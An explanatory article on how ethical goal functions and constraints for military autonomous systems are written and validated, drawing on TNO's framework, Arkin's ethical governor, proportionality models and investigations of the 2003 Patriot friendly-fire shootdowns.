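# Expert validation of ethical objectives for military autonomous systems

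## What is an ethical objective for a military machine, and what does validating it mean?

An ethical objective for a military machine is a written standard, often a mathematical one, that lets the machine rank the possible results of its actions by moral and legal values as well as military ones. It matters for any system that chooses between courses of action, such as a drone that plans its own search route, a ship's defence system that selects which incoming missile to engage first, or a planning program that ranks plans for a commander. Such a system needs a way to score outcomes so that it can compare its options. It also needs limits on what it may do, however good the score. People have to write both the scoring method and the limits, and someone then has to check that they are right.

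Most public debate about these machines is about lethal autonomous weapon systems, roughly weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted that international forums still have no agreed definition of them. Written objectives matter for a wider class of systems, including software that only recommends. They also became more pressing in April 2026, when the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to Bloomberg's report on the revision, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine envisions systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for such decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in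 the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Scores and limits

Elands, Huizing and colleagues (2019), in *Governing ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent systems*, explained the idea of a score with a car. The five authors worked at TNO, a Dutch research institute, on programmes for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Their car has to take a passenger from A to B, and four goals bear on how it does so: travel time, the passenger's comfort, the effect on the environment and road safety. A goal function is a mathematical function that combines several goals of this kind into one value. In its simplest form it gives each goal a weight, multiplies, and adds up:

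score = (w₁ × time) + (w₂ × comfort) + (w₃ × environment) + (w₄ × safety)

The figures below are invented because the article gives none. Each route has a score out of ten for each goal, where ten is best. The hurried passenger's weights are 0.6 for time, 0.2 for comfort, and 0.1 each for environment and safety. The town council, which is affected by the traffic, sets weights of 0.2 for time, 0.1 for comfort, 0.2 for environment and 0.5 for safety.

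| Route | Time | Comfort | Environment | Safety | Score with the passenger's weights | Score with the council's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the town | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Ring road | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

The car drives through the town under the first set of weights and around it under the second. The roads are the same and the arithmetic is correct both times. The disagreement is entirely about the weights, and testing the car's software can't settle it.

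Unlike a weighted goal, which a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh, a constraint is a limit the system may not cross. If the constraint is "never drive on the pavement", the software rejects every route that breaks it before comparing the rest. Software engineers who write requirements make much the same distinction. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates hard goals, which a system must satisfy, from soft goals, which capture qualities such as privacy or discomfort.

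In the military version, an ethical goal function scores outcomes by moral and legal values. The mission goal function, written for one operation, combines it with the commander's military goals. Elands and colleagues describe a system that estimates the current state of the world, predicts how each course of action would change it, scores the predicted outcomes and selects the best plan. It then explains that plan to the commander, who can approve or veto it. They also suggest hard-coding some rules as red lines. They concede that this may exclude some better-scoring plans, but say it will make the system's behaviour easier for people to understand and trust.

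Another choice is how to handle uncertainty. A shot may miss, so one plan has several possible outcomes, and the software must combine their scores into a single number. Elands and colleagues mention two ways to do this: taking the probability-weighted average, or using only the worst case. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that firing now gives a nine-in-ten chance of a result worth 10 and a one-in-ten chance of hitting bystanders, scored at −50. The average is 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting is worth 2 for certain. A system that uses averages would therefore fire, while one that uses the worst case would wait. The choice of method, which an engineer might take for a technical setting, determines how much risk to bystanders the machine will accept.

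An ethical goal function need not be a weighted sum. A later TNO chapter by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, defines the term broadly as a goal function that also models moral values. Its examples include systems that reason from logical rules about what one must or may do.

### The legal terms

A scenario in the same chapter makes the law easier to follow. Terrorists have attacked a military base in a city for months with car bombs that look like civilian traffic. The drivers accelerate as they near the gate, which leaves the guards very little time. The base commander therefore installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle inside a marked zone once a human guard has given the order. Heijnen and colleagues warn that the guns may hit bystanders and that the guard may misidentify a vehicle, either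 taking a harmless car for a bomb or letting a bomb through.

International humanitarian law, which military lawyers also call the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. It applies to all sides, regardless of who started the fighting or why. Much of it is written in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and part of it is customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

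The rule of distinction requires those who fight to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. At the gate, the driver of a car bomb is a lawful target, but for a few seconds may look identical to a frightened commuter who hit the wrong pedal and must not be attacked.

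Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, so a bad result does not by itself prove a breach. The rule protects only civilians, but an ethical objective can cover more than the law does. For example, a commander will want the goal function to count a soldier from the base who stands in the line of fire, although the legal comparison leaves him out.

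Rules of engagement are orders that define when and how troops may use force in a given operation. They are often stricter than the law, since a government may have political reasons to hold its troops back. For the gate guns, they might specify how fast a car must be moving before the guns may fire, or what warning the guard must give first. In the TNO framework, they are the constraints on a mission. Elands and colleagues observe that such rules often need further interpretation lower down the chain of command, sometimes under severe time pressure.

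In a weapon review, a state examines whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires states that have joined the treaty to carry out these reviews. The guns would have to pass one before entering service.

### Building the thing right and building the right thing

In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that the specification and the resulting behaviour are what the responsible people want. NASA's guidance for systems engineers frames them as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" The two checks usually need different people. In the same guidance, engineers and technicians generally run verification tests in a controlled environment, while typical users take part in validation tests under realistic conditions.

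A friendly-fire incident in the Iraq war shows how much the answers can differ. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's reply system had a fault that its crew did not know about, and its flight profile met the criteria as it began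 its descent. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they complied with their rules of engagement when they fired.

So the software did what its programmers had specified. An engineer who tested it in a laboratory with that flight profile, using the written criteria, would have recorded a pass. The board objected to the criteria, which it thought should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

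The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar view of the whole Patriot system, judging its software and operating rules "a poor match" for the conditions in Iraq. Patriot ran largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software, a design that would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in thirty days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

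Neither inquiry used the terms verification and validation, and the case does not fit them neatly. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including missing communications equipment, aircraft routing, the fault in the Tornado, and rules of engagement that it found not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the fault in the Tornado. The case shows that a specification can fail in the field even after every test against it has succeeded. It does not show that officers avoid the mistakes engineers make, because rules of engagement come from the military side.

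The US military already has a procedure for deciding who validates, though only for models and simulations. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) gives the final decision to whichever body knows the subject. The Defense Intelligence Agency decides whether a simulation represents foreign forces properly, and the Defense Health Agency does the same for medical models. In that instruction, validation means checking whether a model matches the real world closely enough for its purpose. Intelligence analysts can compare a simulated tank brigade with what they know of a real one, but nobody can look up the correct weight for a bystander's life in the same way. Validating an ethical objective means asking the people who answer for the machine's conduct whether this is what they want from it, so the choice of people matters much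 more than it does for a simulation.

### Who counts as an expert

A subject-matter expert is a person with professional knowledge of the field in which others will use a system. For military machines, these experts are mainly officers, military lawyers and government officials. Heijnen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, listing subject-matter experts separately from the lawyers, policymakers, legislators and operational users who also take part in the work.

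These people know different things. In the gate gun example, the operator is the guard, who knows what the road looks like at rush hour, how often innocent drivers speed up, and how much of a warning display anyone can read in three seconds. An objective that assumes a calm and attentive guard will look wrong to him at once. The commander knows what the base is for, what else the troops have to do that day, and how much danger to the troops is worth accepting to spare people outside the gate. She also gives the orders and may have to answer for the result.

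A military lawyer can say whether a proposed rule for firing stays within the law and the rules of engagement, and which facts a court would look at afterwards. Choosing the weights within the lawful range takes a different skill. An official in a defence or foreign ministry knows why the government sent the force, what it has promised its allies, and which lawful acts would still wreck the mission politically.

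The legislator fits the word "expert" least well. A member of parliament may know nothing about guns or targeting, but a legislature has the authority to decide on behalf of a society which values come first, and voters can remove its members if they decide badly. Elands and colleagues give the legislature the task of specifying the ethical and legal goals. People who speak of "expert validation" often confuse the knowledge needed to recognize a mistaken objective with the authority to decide what the objective should be.

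### The claim of 2019

At the very end of the TNO article, Elands and colleagues write that their framework needs further substantiation and validation through a research programme. They say this "cannot be established by scientists and engineers alone", so the work must "ideally" be done together with subject-matter experts at the military and governmental level. The first item in the programme is the conception, verification and validation of ethical and mission goal functions, so the claim covers the objectives themselves. It also covers the other items, which concern how whole teams of people and machines behave and how to build and test the systems.

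The word "ideally" softens the claim, and the article reports no experiment or comparison to support it. The claim rests on an argument about responsibility: choices about values belong to the legislature, the government and the commander, and a manufacturer's programmers should not end up making them in code. That argument is reasonable, but it does not show that officers and officials, if asked, would find the faults that engineers miss or agree with one another.

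The paper claimed four improvements for the framework as a whole. The public and outside organisations could inspect the goal function, goals would be set separately from the software that pursues them, actions would connect directly to the aims of the mission, and responsibility for ethical values would lie at the proper level. The paper acknowledged that these claims "remain to be validated through scientific research" and announced a first set of experiments, on how people choose between outcomes, for the coming year.

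## Can moral and legal limits in war be written for a machine?

Designers writing these limits for a machine have three broad choices. They can give it only rules, which permit, forbid or require particular actions. They can give it only weighted goals and let it pick the action that scores best. Or they can combine the two, so that fixed limits remove some options and the scores rank the rest. Elands and colleagues built their framework on weighted goals and mentioned the combination as "an interesting option".

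Elands and colleagues first considered using rules alone. They saw real advantages in this, because people can read a rule and can generally tell afterwards whether a machine broke it. They decided against it because someone would have to write a rule for every situation the machine might meet, which they thought hardly feasible in practice, and because rules can conflict. Suppose a defence system must protect a base and must never fire towards a school, and a drone approaches the base from over the school. One rule has to give way, and they hold that only a trade-off between the results of the available actions can settle which.

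That second objection is weaker than it looks, because software can also rank its rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes Ethan, a program that does this for unmanned aircraft. A planner proposes several flight plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as the ban on hitting people or the rules of the air. Ethan then picks the plan whose violations rank as least serious, without using weights. Its developers used model checking, a method that searches all the states a program can reach, to confirm that Ethan broke a principle only when every other plan was worse. But "worse" means worse according to the ranking the developers supplied, so the proof is verification in the sense of the previous section. A strict ranking also has the drawback that the smallest breach of the top principle counts for more than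 any number of breaches of lower ones.

Weights alone may not preserve the priorities that designers intend. Engineers at the Bristol Robotics Lab built small robots that simulate their possible actions and score each one on how close people come to danger, how close the robot comes to danger and how close it gets to its goal. The robot adds up the weighted scores and chooses the action with the best total. Its designers wanted people to come before robots, but a weighted sum ensures this only if the weight on people is large enough in every situation the robot meets. To verify the first version, researchers converted the scores into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. Dennis and Fisher doubt that a function can easily capture human well-being, and they warn that optimising many objectives at once makes a system harder to inspect and verify.

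### Arkin's ethical governor

The main early rule-based design for weapons came from Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech, whom Dennis and Fisher describe as generally credited with the first working program for explicit ethical reasoning. Their "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. It is a separate module between a robot's planning software and its weapons. Whenever the planner proposes a lethal action, the governor intercepts it and works through these steps:

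1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the authorised zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks the statements against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One violation is enough to block the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires force against this kind of target. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
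4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings.
5. It compares the remaining harm with the military importance of the target, and lets the robot fire only if the harm is acceptable.

When a rule blocks an attack, the governor reports which one, so that a person or the planner can look for an alternative.

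Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an authorised zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a weapon release position that would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

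The taxi passed the check at step five, where the prototype used a table with five levels of military necessity as rows and four levels of collateral damage as columns. Each cell was marked "permissible" or "forbidden". Low collateral damage was permissible at the necessity level set for the convoy, and even high collateral damage was permissible at the highest level. The designers called the entries purely hypothetical, which was fair for a prototype. The best-known rule-based design therefore has firm rules for hospitals and cemeteries, but somebody still has to fill in its table for proportionality.

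*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of such programs, found no known governor able to make the inferences that a proportionality judgement requires. The earlier steps also depend on accurate target identification, which Arkin's team took for granted. Dennis and Fisher point out that the test scenarios supplied the necessary information up front. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, observes that ethical decisions often depend on how a system classifies objects, and that people find it increasingly hard to understand how deep-learning software classifies them. If the software mistakes a market crowd for a group of soldiers, the governor will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong facts.

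Arkin presented the design cautiously. In his 2007 report, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). He later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the work.

### One number in an air-defence example

Weighted goals would replace the governor's table with a calculation, and a small invented example shows what goes into it. An air-defence system protects a base beside a town from a wave of attack drones. Option A stops 90% of the drones, with 0.3 expected civilian casualties from stray rounds and falling debris. Option B stops 60%, with 0.05 expected casualties. The system scores each option like this:

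score = share of drones stopped − (w × expected civilian casualties)

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.575 | A |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Tie |
| 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |

Option A stops an extra 0.30 of the wave but causes an extra 0.25 casualties, so the choice flips at w = 0.30 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2. The system accepts the extra danger to the town if w is below 1.2, and the extra danger to the base if w is above it. The moral decision therefore depends entirely on w, which looks like any other setting in the code.

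The weight is also hard to interpret. In a wave of 20 drones, where A stops six more than B, a weight of 1.2 makes one civilian casualty equal to 24 stopped drones. In a wave of 100, the same weight makes one casualty equal to 120. The exchange rate changes with the size of the wave because the formula uses the share of drones stopped. An engineer could easily choose shares for convenience.

A constraint could also forbid any option that exceeds 0.1 expected civilian casualties. The system would then reject A before computing any score and choose B whatever w is. Such a red line is attractive because people who could never agree on w may agree on a limit. But the choice now depends on where the limit is set, as it did on w before. A limit of 0.3 would allow A again, while a limit of 0.04 would also rule out B, and the system would have to hold its fire.

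A limit can also cause harm that its author did not foresee. Of 20 drones, A lets two through and B lets eight through. Suppose each drone that gets through causes an average of 0.1 civilian casualties in the town. A then leads to 0.5 casualties (0.3 from the defence and 0.2 from the drones), while B leads to 0.85. The limit covered only the harm that the defenders cause, so it led to the choice of B, which hurts more civilians. Some people would defend that result on the ground that soldiers are responsible for their own actions in a way that they are not for the enemy's, while others would find it perverse. Whoever writes the limit has to adopt one of these positions, perhaps without noticing.

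Spiegel argues that attempts to reconcile duty-based and outcome-based ethics lead to contradictions. The article's example is a rescue robot. On one view the number of lives saved is decisive, while on the other everyone has an equal claim to rescue, however large their group. This criticism goes too far if it is aimed at the software, because a program can apply a limit first and a score second without contradicting itself. But it is relevant to the reasons behind the program. If the number of casualties matters, someone has to explain why stopping more drones can justify more casualties up to 0.1 but no further.

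### What counts as excessive?

The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", but the law sets no number for it, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, point out that every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is much less clear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. If the enemy's high command met in one of those buildings, equally reasonable commanders could disagree about attacking it.

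The law judges proportionality by what a reasonable attacker would have decided in the circumstances. A commander has to state the advantage and the harm he expected and argue that the balance was acceptable. He does not have to say how much each additional civilian death counted, and probably could not, but a programmer has to specify that weight.

Armed forces already put numbers on civilian harm. Elands and colleagues note that militaries have partly automated collateral damage estimation, and that the designers of those algorithms decided which information mattered and how to treat uncertainty. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in targeting decisions, takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from a US military concept, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. Such figures help, but they only estimate or cap civilian harm and don't weigh it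 against military advantage. An attack that would probably kill one civilian might fall under the cap and still be excessive if it destroyed only an empty truck. A cap is therefore an extra constraint, like the 0.1 above, and cannot replace the proportionality test.

Zurek and colleagues went further and tried to write the test itself. They started from NATO's targeting procedure, the sequence of steps a commander follows from setting goals to assessing an attack, and extracted the legal checks in it. In their model, software first generates the available options, predicts the possible results of each and rates those results for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians. It then takes the probability-weighted average of the ratings. Separate modules then apply the tests:

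- Among targets that offer comparable advantage, choose the one with the least expected civilian harm. This comes from Article 57(3) of the first Additional Protocol.
- Reject any option whose harm is too high relative to its advantage, with a fixed ratio, p, as the boundary.
- Choose the option with the best feasible ratio of advantage to harm.
- Reject options that break weapons treaties or fall short of the commander's minimum goals.

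The software ranks whatever passes these tests according to its military advantage. The authors want the tests to use explicit rules because people must be able to justify an attack afterwards. Machine learning could handle tasks such as recognising objects.

Like the drone example, their model leaves one number unspecified, the limit p on casualties per unit of military advantage. If the share of drones stopped stands for military advantage, option A causes 0.33 casualties per unit and option B causes 0.08. A is therefore unlawful if p is 0.2, but both options are lawful if p is 0.4.

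The order of the tests matters too. A third, weak option, C, might stop 10% of the drones with 0.005 expected casualties. C has the best ratio of advantage to harm, so on a literal reading of the formulas B fails the third test. If the commander insists on stopping at least half the drones, C fails the fourth, leaving no options, and the system does nothing while the whole wave comes in. An engineer could fix this by applying the commander's minimum first, and the system would then choose B. But each formula looks sensible by itself, so people find this sort of fault by working through a case with someone who knows what the commander wants.

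Zurek and colleagues think the main obstacle is rating the expected harm and advantage, which they call both a technical and a moral difficulty, rather than the reasoning and balancing. A commander could supply the ratings, or software could produce them using formulas that people write or examples that people label. Their model assumes that other components handle two more hard tasks, generating the options and recognising unlawful targets. They expect software to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but consider it much harder to recognise a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting. They leave out the details of weapons treaties, make no claim about any actual weapon, and assume that the legal rules already reflect the relevant ethics. The study therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that software can apply the legal tests openly and consistently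 if someone supplies sound ratings and a value for p.

### When circumstances change

Even a good set of ratings can go out of date during an operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting humanitarian law, makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The user of a weapon that selects its own targets does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, so before switching it on she has to judge every strike it might make. But a civilian vehicle that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so, and the military advantage of destroying one of two identical objects depends on how the wider battle is going.

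People are harder still. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC concludes that judgements about whether a person is protected "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". It is more cautious about the definitions of combatants and military objectives in general, which it says resist being entirely reduced to a formula.

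The TNO framework has a partial answer. The commander writes a new mission goal function for each operation and can also question the system about hypothetical situations. This handles changes between missions better than changes during one, when there may be no time even to use the veto. Elands and colleagues also write that anyone who intervenes against the machine's plan will be accountable for disregarding the boundaries that the legislator or the military authorities set, and may have to justify the intervention to judicial authorities. That rule would discourage a commander from intervening even when she sees that the weights no longer fit the situation.

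The ICRC's own remedy is to restrict the circumstances in which autonomous weapons are used. It wants a treaty that confines them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to places without civilians. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale, and would require human supervision. Despite its doubts about formulas, the organisation relies heavily on fixed limits, but it applies them to the circumstances of use. A timer or a boundary on a map is easy to write for a machine, and it leaves fewer possible strikes for a person to judge in advance. In the drone example, these rules would not let an autonomous system choose either option while civilians were in danger. They would not cover software that only advised a commander on the choice, because the paper leaves decision aids out of its scope.

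### Should a machine make the judgement at all?

Even if engineers solved these problems, and a machine could recognise surrender and rate harm as well as a good officer, one objection would remain. Handing a life-and-death decision to a machine, it holds, diminishes the moral agency of the person who uses it and the dignity of the person it strikes. On this view, killing someone in war can be justified only if another person has considered that life and can answer for taking it. The argument relies on a common philosophical account of agency. As Spiegel summarises it, a full agent deliberates about its own goals and machines do not, so most philosophers deny that machines can bear moral responsibility, though Spiegel doubts that the boundary is absolute. An ICRC expert put the objection more concretely in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026),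 saying that weapons which deliberately target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres take nearly the opposite view. They argue that once lethal autonomous weapons are sophisticated enough, they could become the only ethical means of waging war, and should then replace human fighters. This condition is demanding, but if machines met it, they would spare some civilians whom a frightened gunner would have shot, and the gunner's moral agency would do little for those civilians. Better test scores cannot settle the dispute, because it is about whether the way someone is killed matters apart from the results.

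Another reply is that people still make the decision, only earlier. Elands and colleagues want the machine to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information. Zurek and colleagues point out that human judgement shapes even a fully automatic rating, through the formulas or the labelled examples, but they leave open whether this amounts to human control. A defender of the dignity objection can answer that a legislator who approved a weight last year never considered the man now in front of the sensor. The same is true of much artillery fire, where the gunners never see the people they kill, so the defender needs to explain why targeting by sensor is worse than targeting by map coordinate. The objection applies much less to a system that shoots at drones, because its targets are machines and the people at risk are bystanders.

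The ICRC draws its line in roughly the same place. According to its advocacy paper (ICRC, 2026), it aims to prevent the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all of them. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Its reasons were mostly practical. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it feared they would spread to policing and to armed groups. It also objected that the experts' draft contained no such ban and had dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature.

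States have not settled this question. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the members did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity. In the meantime, existing humanitarian law applies, and each state has to work out for itself what limits to write into its machines.

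## What goes wrong when engineers set and test the objectives alone?

A programmer eventually has to turn the limits a state sets into code, and several things can go wrong if nobody outside the development team checks the result. Engineers can make moral choices without noticing that they are moral. They can fill gaps in a vague specification with guesses, or score the system on something easy to count instead of on the mission's purpose. They can write tests that rely on the same assumptions as the design, and they can leave an objective in the code long after circumstances have changed. Pavaloiu and Kose (2017), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an older textbook warning that engineers who put values directly into a machine may leave something out, but they gave no case in which this happened.

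The Patriot missile system is a well-documented military case. Its crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, and several teams investigated why. Their findings support some of these worries better than others, and much of the blame falls on people who were not engineers.

### Hidden choices and vague specifications

Elands and colleagues use the example of programs that estimate collateral damage. These estimates depend on what the programs' designers discard as noise. In a hypothetical case, a program estimates how many people are inside a warehouse, and its data include three unconfirmed reports that a family sleeps there. The program will give the officer using it an estimate of zero if its designer treats unconfirmed reports as noise, or four or five if the designer counts them. Either way, the designer may think of this choice as cleaning the data, and the officer,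 who sees only the final number, has no reason to ask about it.

If a modern attack goes wrong, it will be hard to say who was responsible, because so many people and programs contribute that hardly anyone understands what each of them added. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Elands and colleagues do not cite an attack that failed because of a designer's hidden choice, so they show that the danger is plausible but not how common it is.

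When a specification is vague, the programmer must knowingly choose how to interpret it. Heijnen and colleagues point out that if a system has to judge whether a situation is safe, someone must first define what safety means and how the system can assess it. They want this done at the design stage, with officials present who can tell developers which requirements are strict and which leave them some freedom. Otherwise a developer ends up deciding how a moral value should affect the system's behaviour, which Heijnen and colleagues consider a poor way to make that decision.

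The specification for the rapid-fire guns at the base gate might tell the developers to "minimise the risk to bystanders" without saying whether a soldier from the base counts as a bystander, or how likely it must be that someone is standing behind the car before the gun holds its fire. A lawyer writing a rule for a human guard can leave such questions to the guard's judgement, but the programmer has to settle them because the gun will do something in every case, so she picks a number herself.

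Heijnen and colleagues do not entirely follow their own advice. In their list of methods for keeping control of military AI, they leave the selection of training data, such as images of representative "hostile vehicles", to AI engineers. In a city where car bombs look like ordinary traffic, the engineer who picks those images comes close to deciding which drivers the guns may fire at.

### Counting the wrong thing

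Elands and colleagues criticize armed forces for often measuring their effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped, when they should measure the effect. They trace the habit to commanders who never spell out in numbers how an action contributes to the aim of the mission. This criticism applies to officers more than to engineers, because the designers of an intelligent system have to state that connection explicitly or the system can't choose between actions.

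Stating precisely how a measure connects to the goal is only a partly convincing remedy, because a team can do so and still choose a bad measure. Software will also optimize for a bad measure more persistently than people do. A planning program that scores sorties will keep scheduling them after the target bridge has fallen, whereas an officer who reports sorties still knows that the point was to destroy the bridge.

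Even with accurate counts, a system's measured performance depends on which denominator someone chooses. In the 2003 war, US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the friendly-fire rate as two in eleven engagements, or 18%, and calls it unacceptable. Measured against the 41,000 coalition sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board considered the missile engagements alone, counted eight successes and one probable success in nine, and called the missile defence "a substantial success". All three figures are correct, but a team that accepted the system on the missile figure alone would have had no reason to look for the fault behind the friendly-fire losses.

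### Tests that cannot fail

Suppose a system picks the plan with the highest score, and its designers test whether it does so in a thousand scenarios. If it is programmed correctly, it will pass every time, whether they valued a bystander's life at one point or at a thousand. The test can catch a programming error but not a wrong weight, because the designers use the same weight to score the plans and to check the system's choice.

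Designers can get the same result less obviously through their choice of scenarios. A classifier might mistake one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. If its designers expect a heavy missile attack, they might test it on 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft, and allow it to misclassify one friendly aircraft. The expected number of friendly aircraft misclassified in this test is 0.1, so the classifier will almost certainly pass. But over 41,000 friendly flights, the same error rate produces about four mistakes. If only nine real missiles arrive in that time, nearly a third of the missile alarms will be false.

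The error rate is invented, but the numbers of flights and missiles come from the Iraq war. The calculation favors the software because it assumes that the software classifies each flight only once. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare failure was likely to affect someone.

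The TNO framework contains a partial safeguard. Elands and colleagues make the manufacturer responsible for testing a system before deployment, but the military authorities supply the mission goal functions and the scenarios. An air-defence officer who knew that the sky would be crowded with friendly aircraft could insist on a test with thousands of them. The safeguard fails if the officers share the designers' assumptions about the next war.

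### Objectives that go out of date

In many older systems, programmers wrote the objective into the same code that works out how to achieve it. Changing the objective then requires changing the software, and Elands and colleagues warn that the old objective may stay in use after the mission, or society's view of what is acceptable, has changed. They want to keep the goal function separate so that the people responsible can revise it.

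This would help, but an objective that is easy to change is also easier to tamper with. Elands and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest secure communication, possibly using blockchain, to keep malicious people away from the ethical goal function. Honest changes are also risky, because if a commander revises a weight the evening before an operation, earlier test results may no longer apply and there may be no time to test again.

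### What investigators found about Patriot

The US Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but from the 1991 Gulf War onwards used it mainly against ballistic missiles. In the 2003 Iraq War, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The crew that hit a British Tornado on 22 March believed they were defending themselves against an anti-radiation missile. In April, the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake, and Patriot missiles shot down the jet, killing its pilot. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

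Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence base at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how such incidents had become almost inevitable in his branch. Its researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley later reviewed twenty years of test reports and assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot.

He found that the developers had automated as much as they could and left the operators to "take care of" the rest. Few people had asked what the rest consisted of, whether a human could do it, or how to train someone for it. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. People on the programme assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

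Meanwhile, the Army was training Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published, thought this training mattered a great deal on the night of 22 March. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So the design depended on a human check that the training had largely removed. It is unclear how much the crew could have checked anyway, since the board says they had about a minute to decide and Hawley says they had less than ten seconds.

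The investigators' main criticisms cover much more than the software:

| Area | What investigators found | Mainly whose job |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq; operators left with tasks that nobody had defined | Developers and the Army offices that ordered the system |
| Testing | Known classification errors, but no test of whether crews could correct them | Developers and Army testers |
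| Training | Routine drills and generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms | Army schools and units |
| Command | Inexperienced soldiers in key posts; a battery whose communications equipment was still in transit; return routes that ignored the Patriot positions | Commanders and air planners |
| The Tornado | A probable power failure in its "friend or foe" system, of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning | The aircraft's designers and maintainers |

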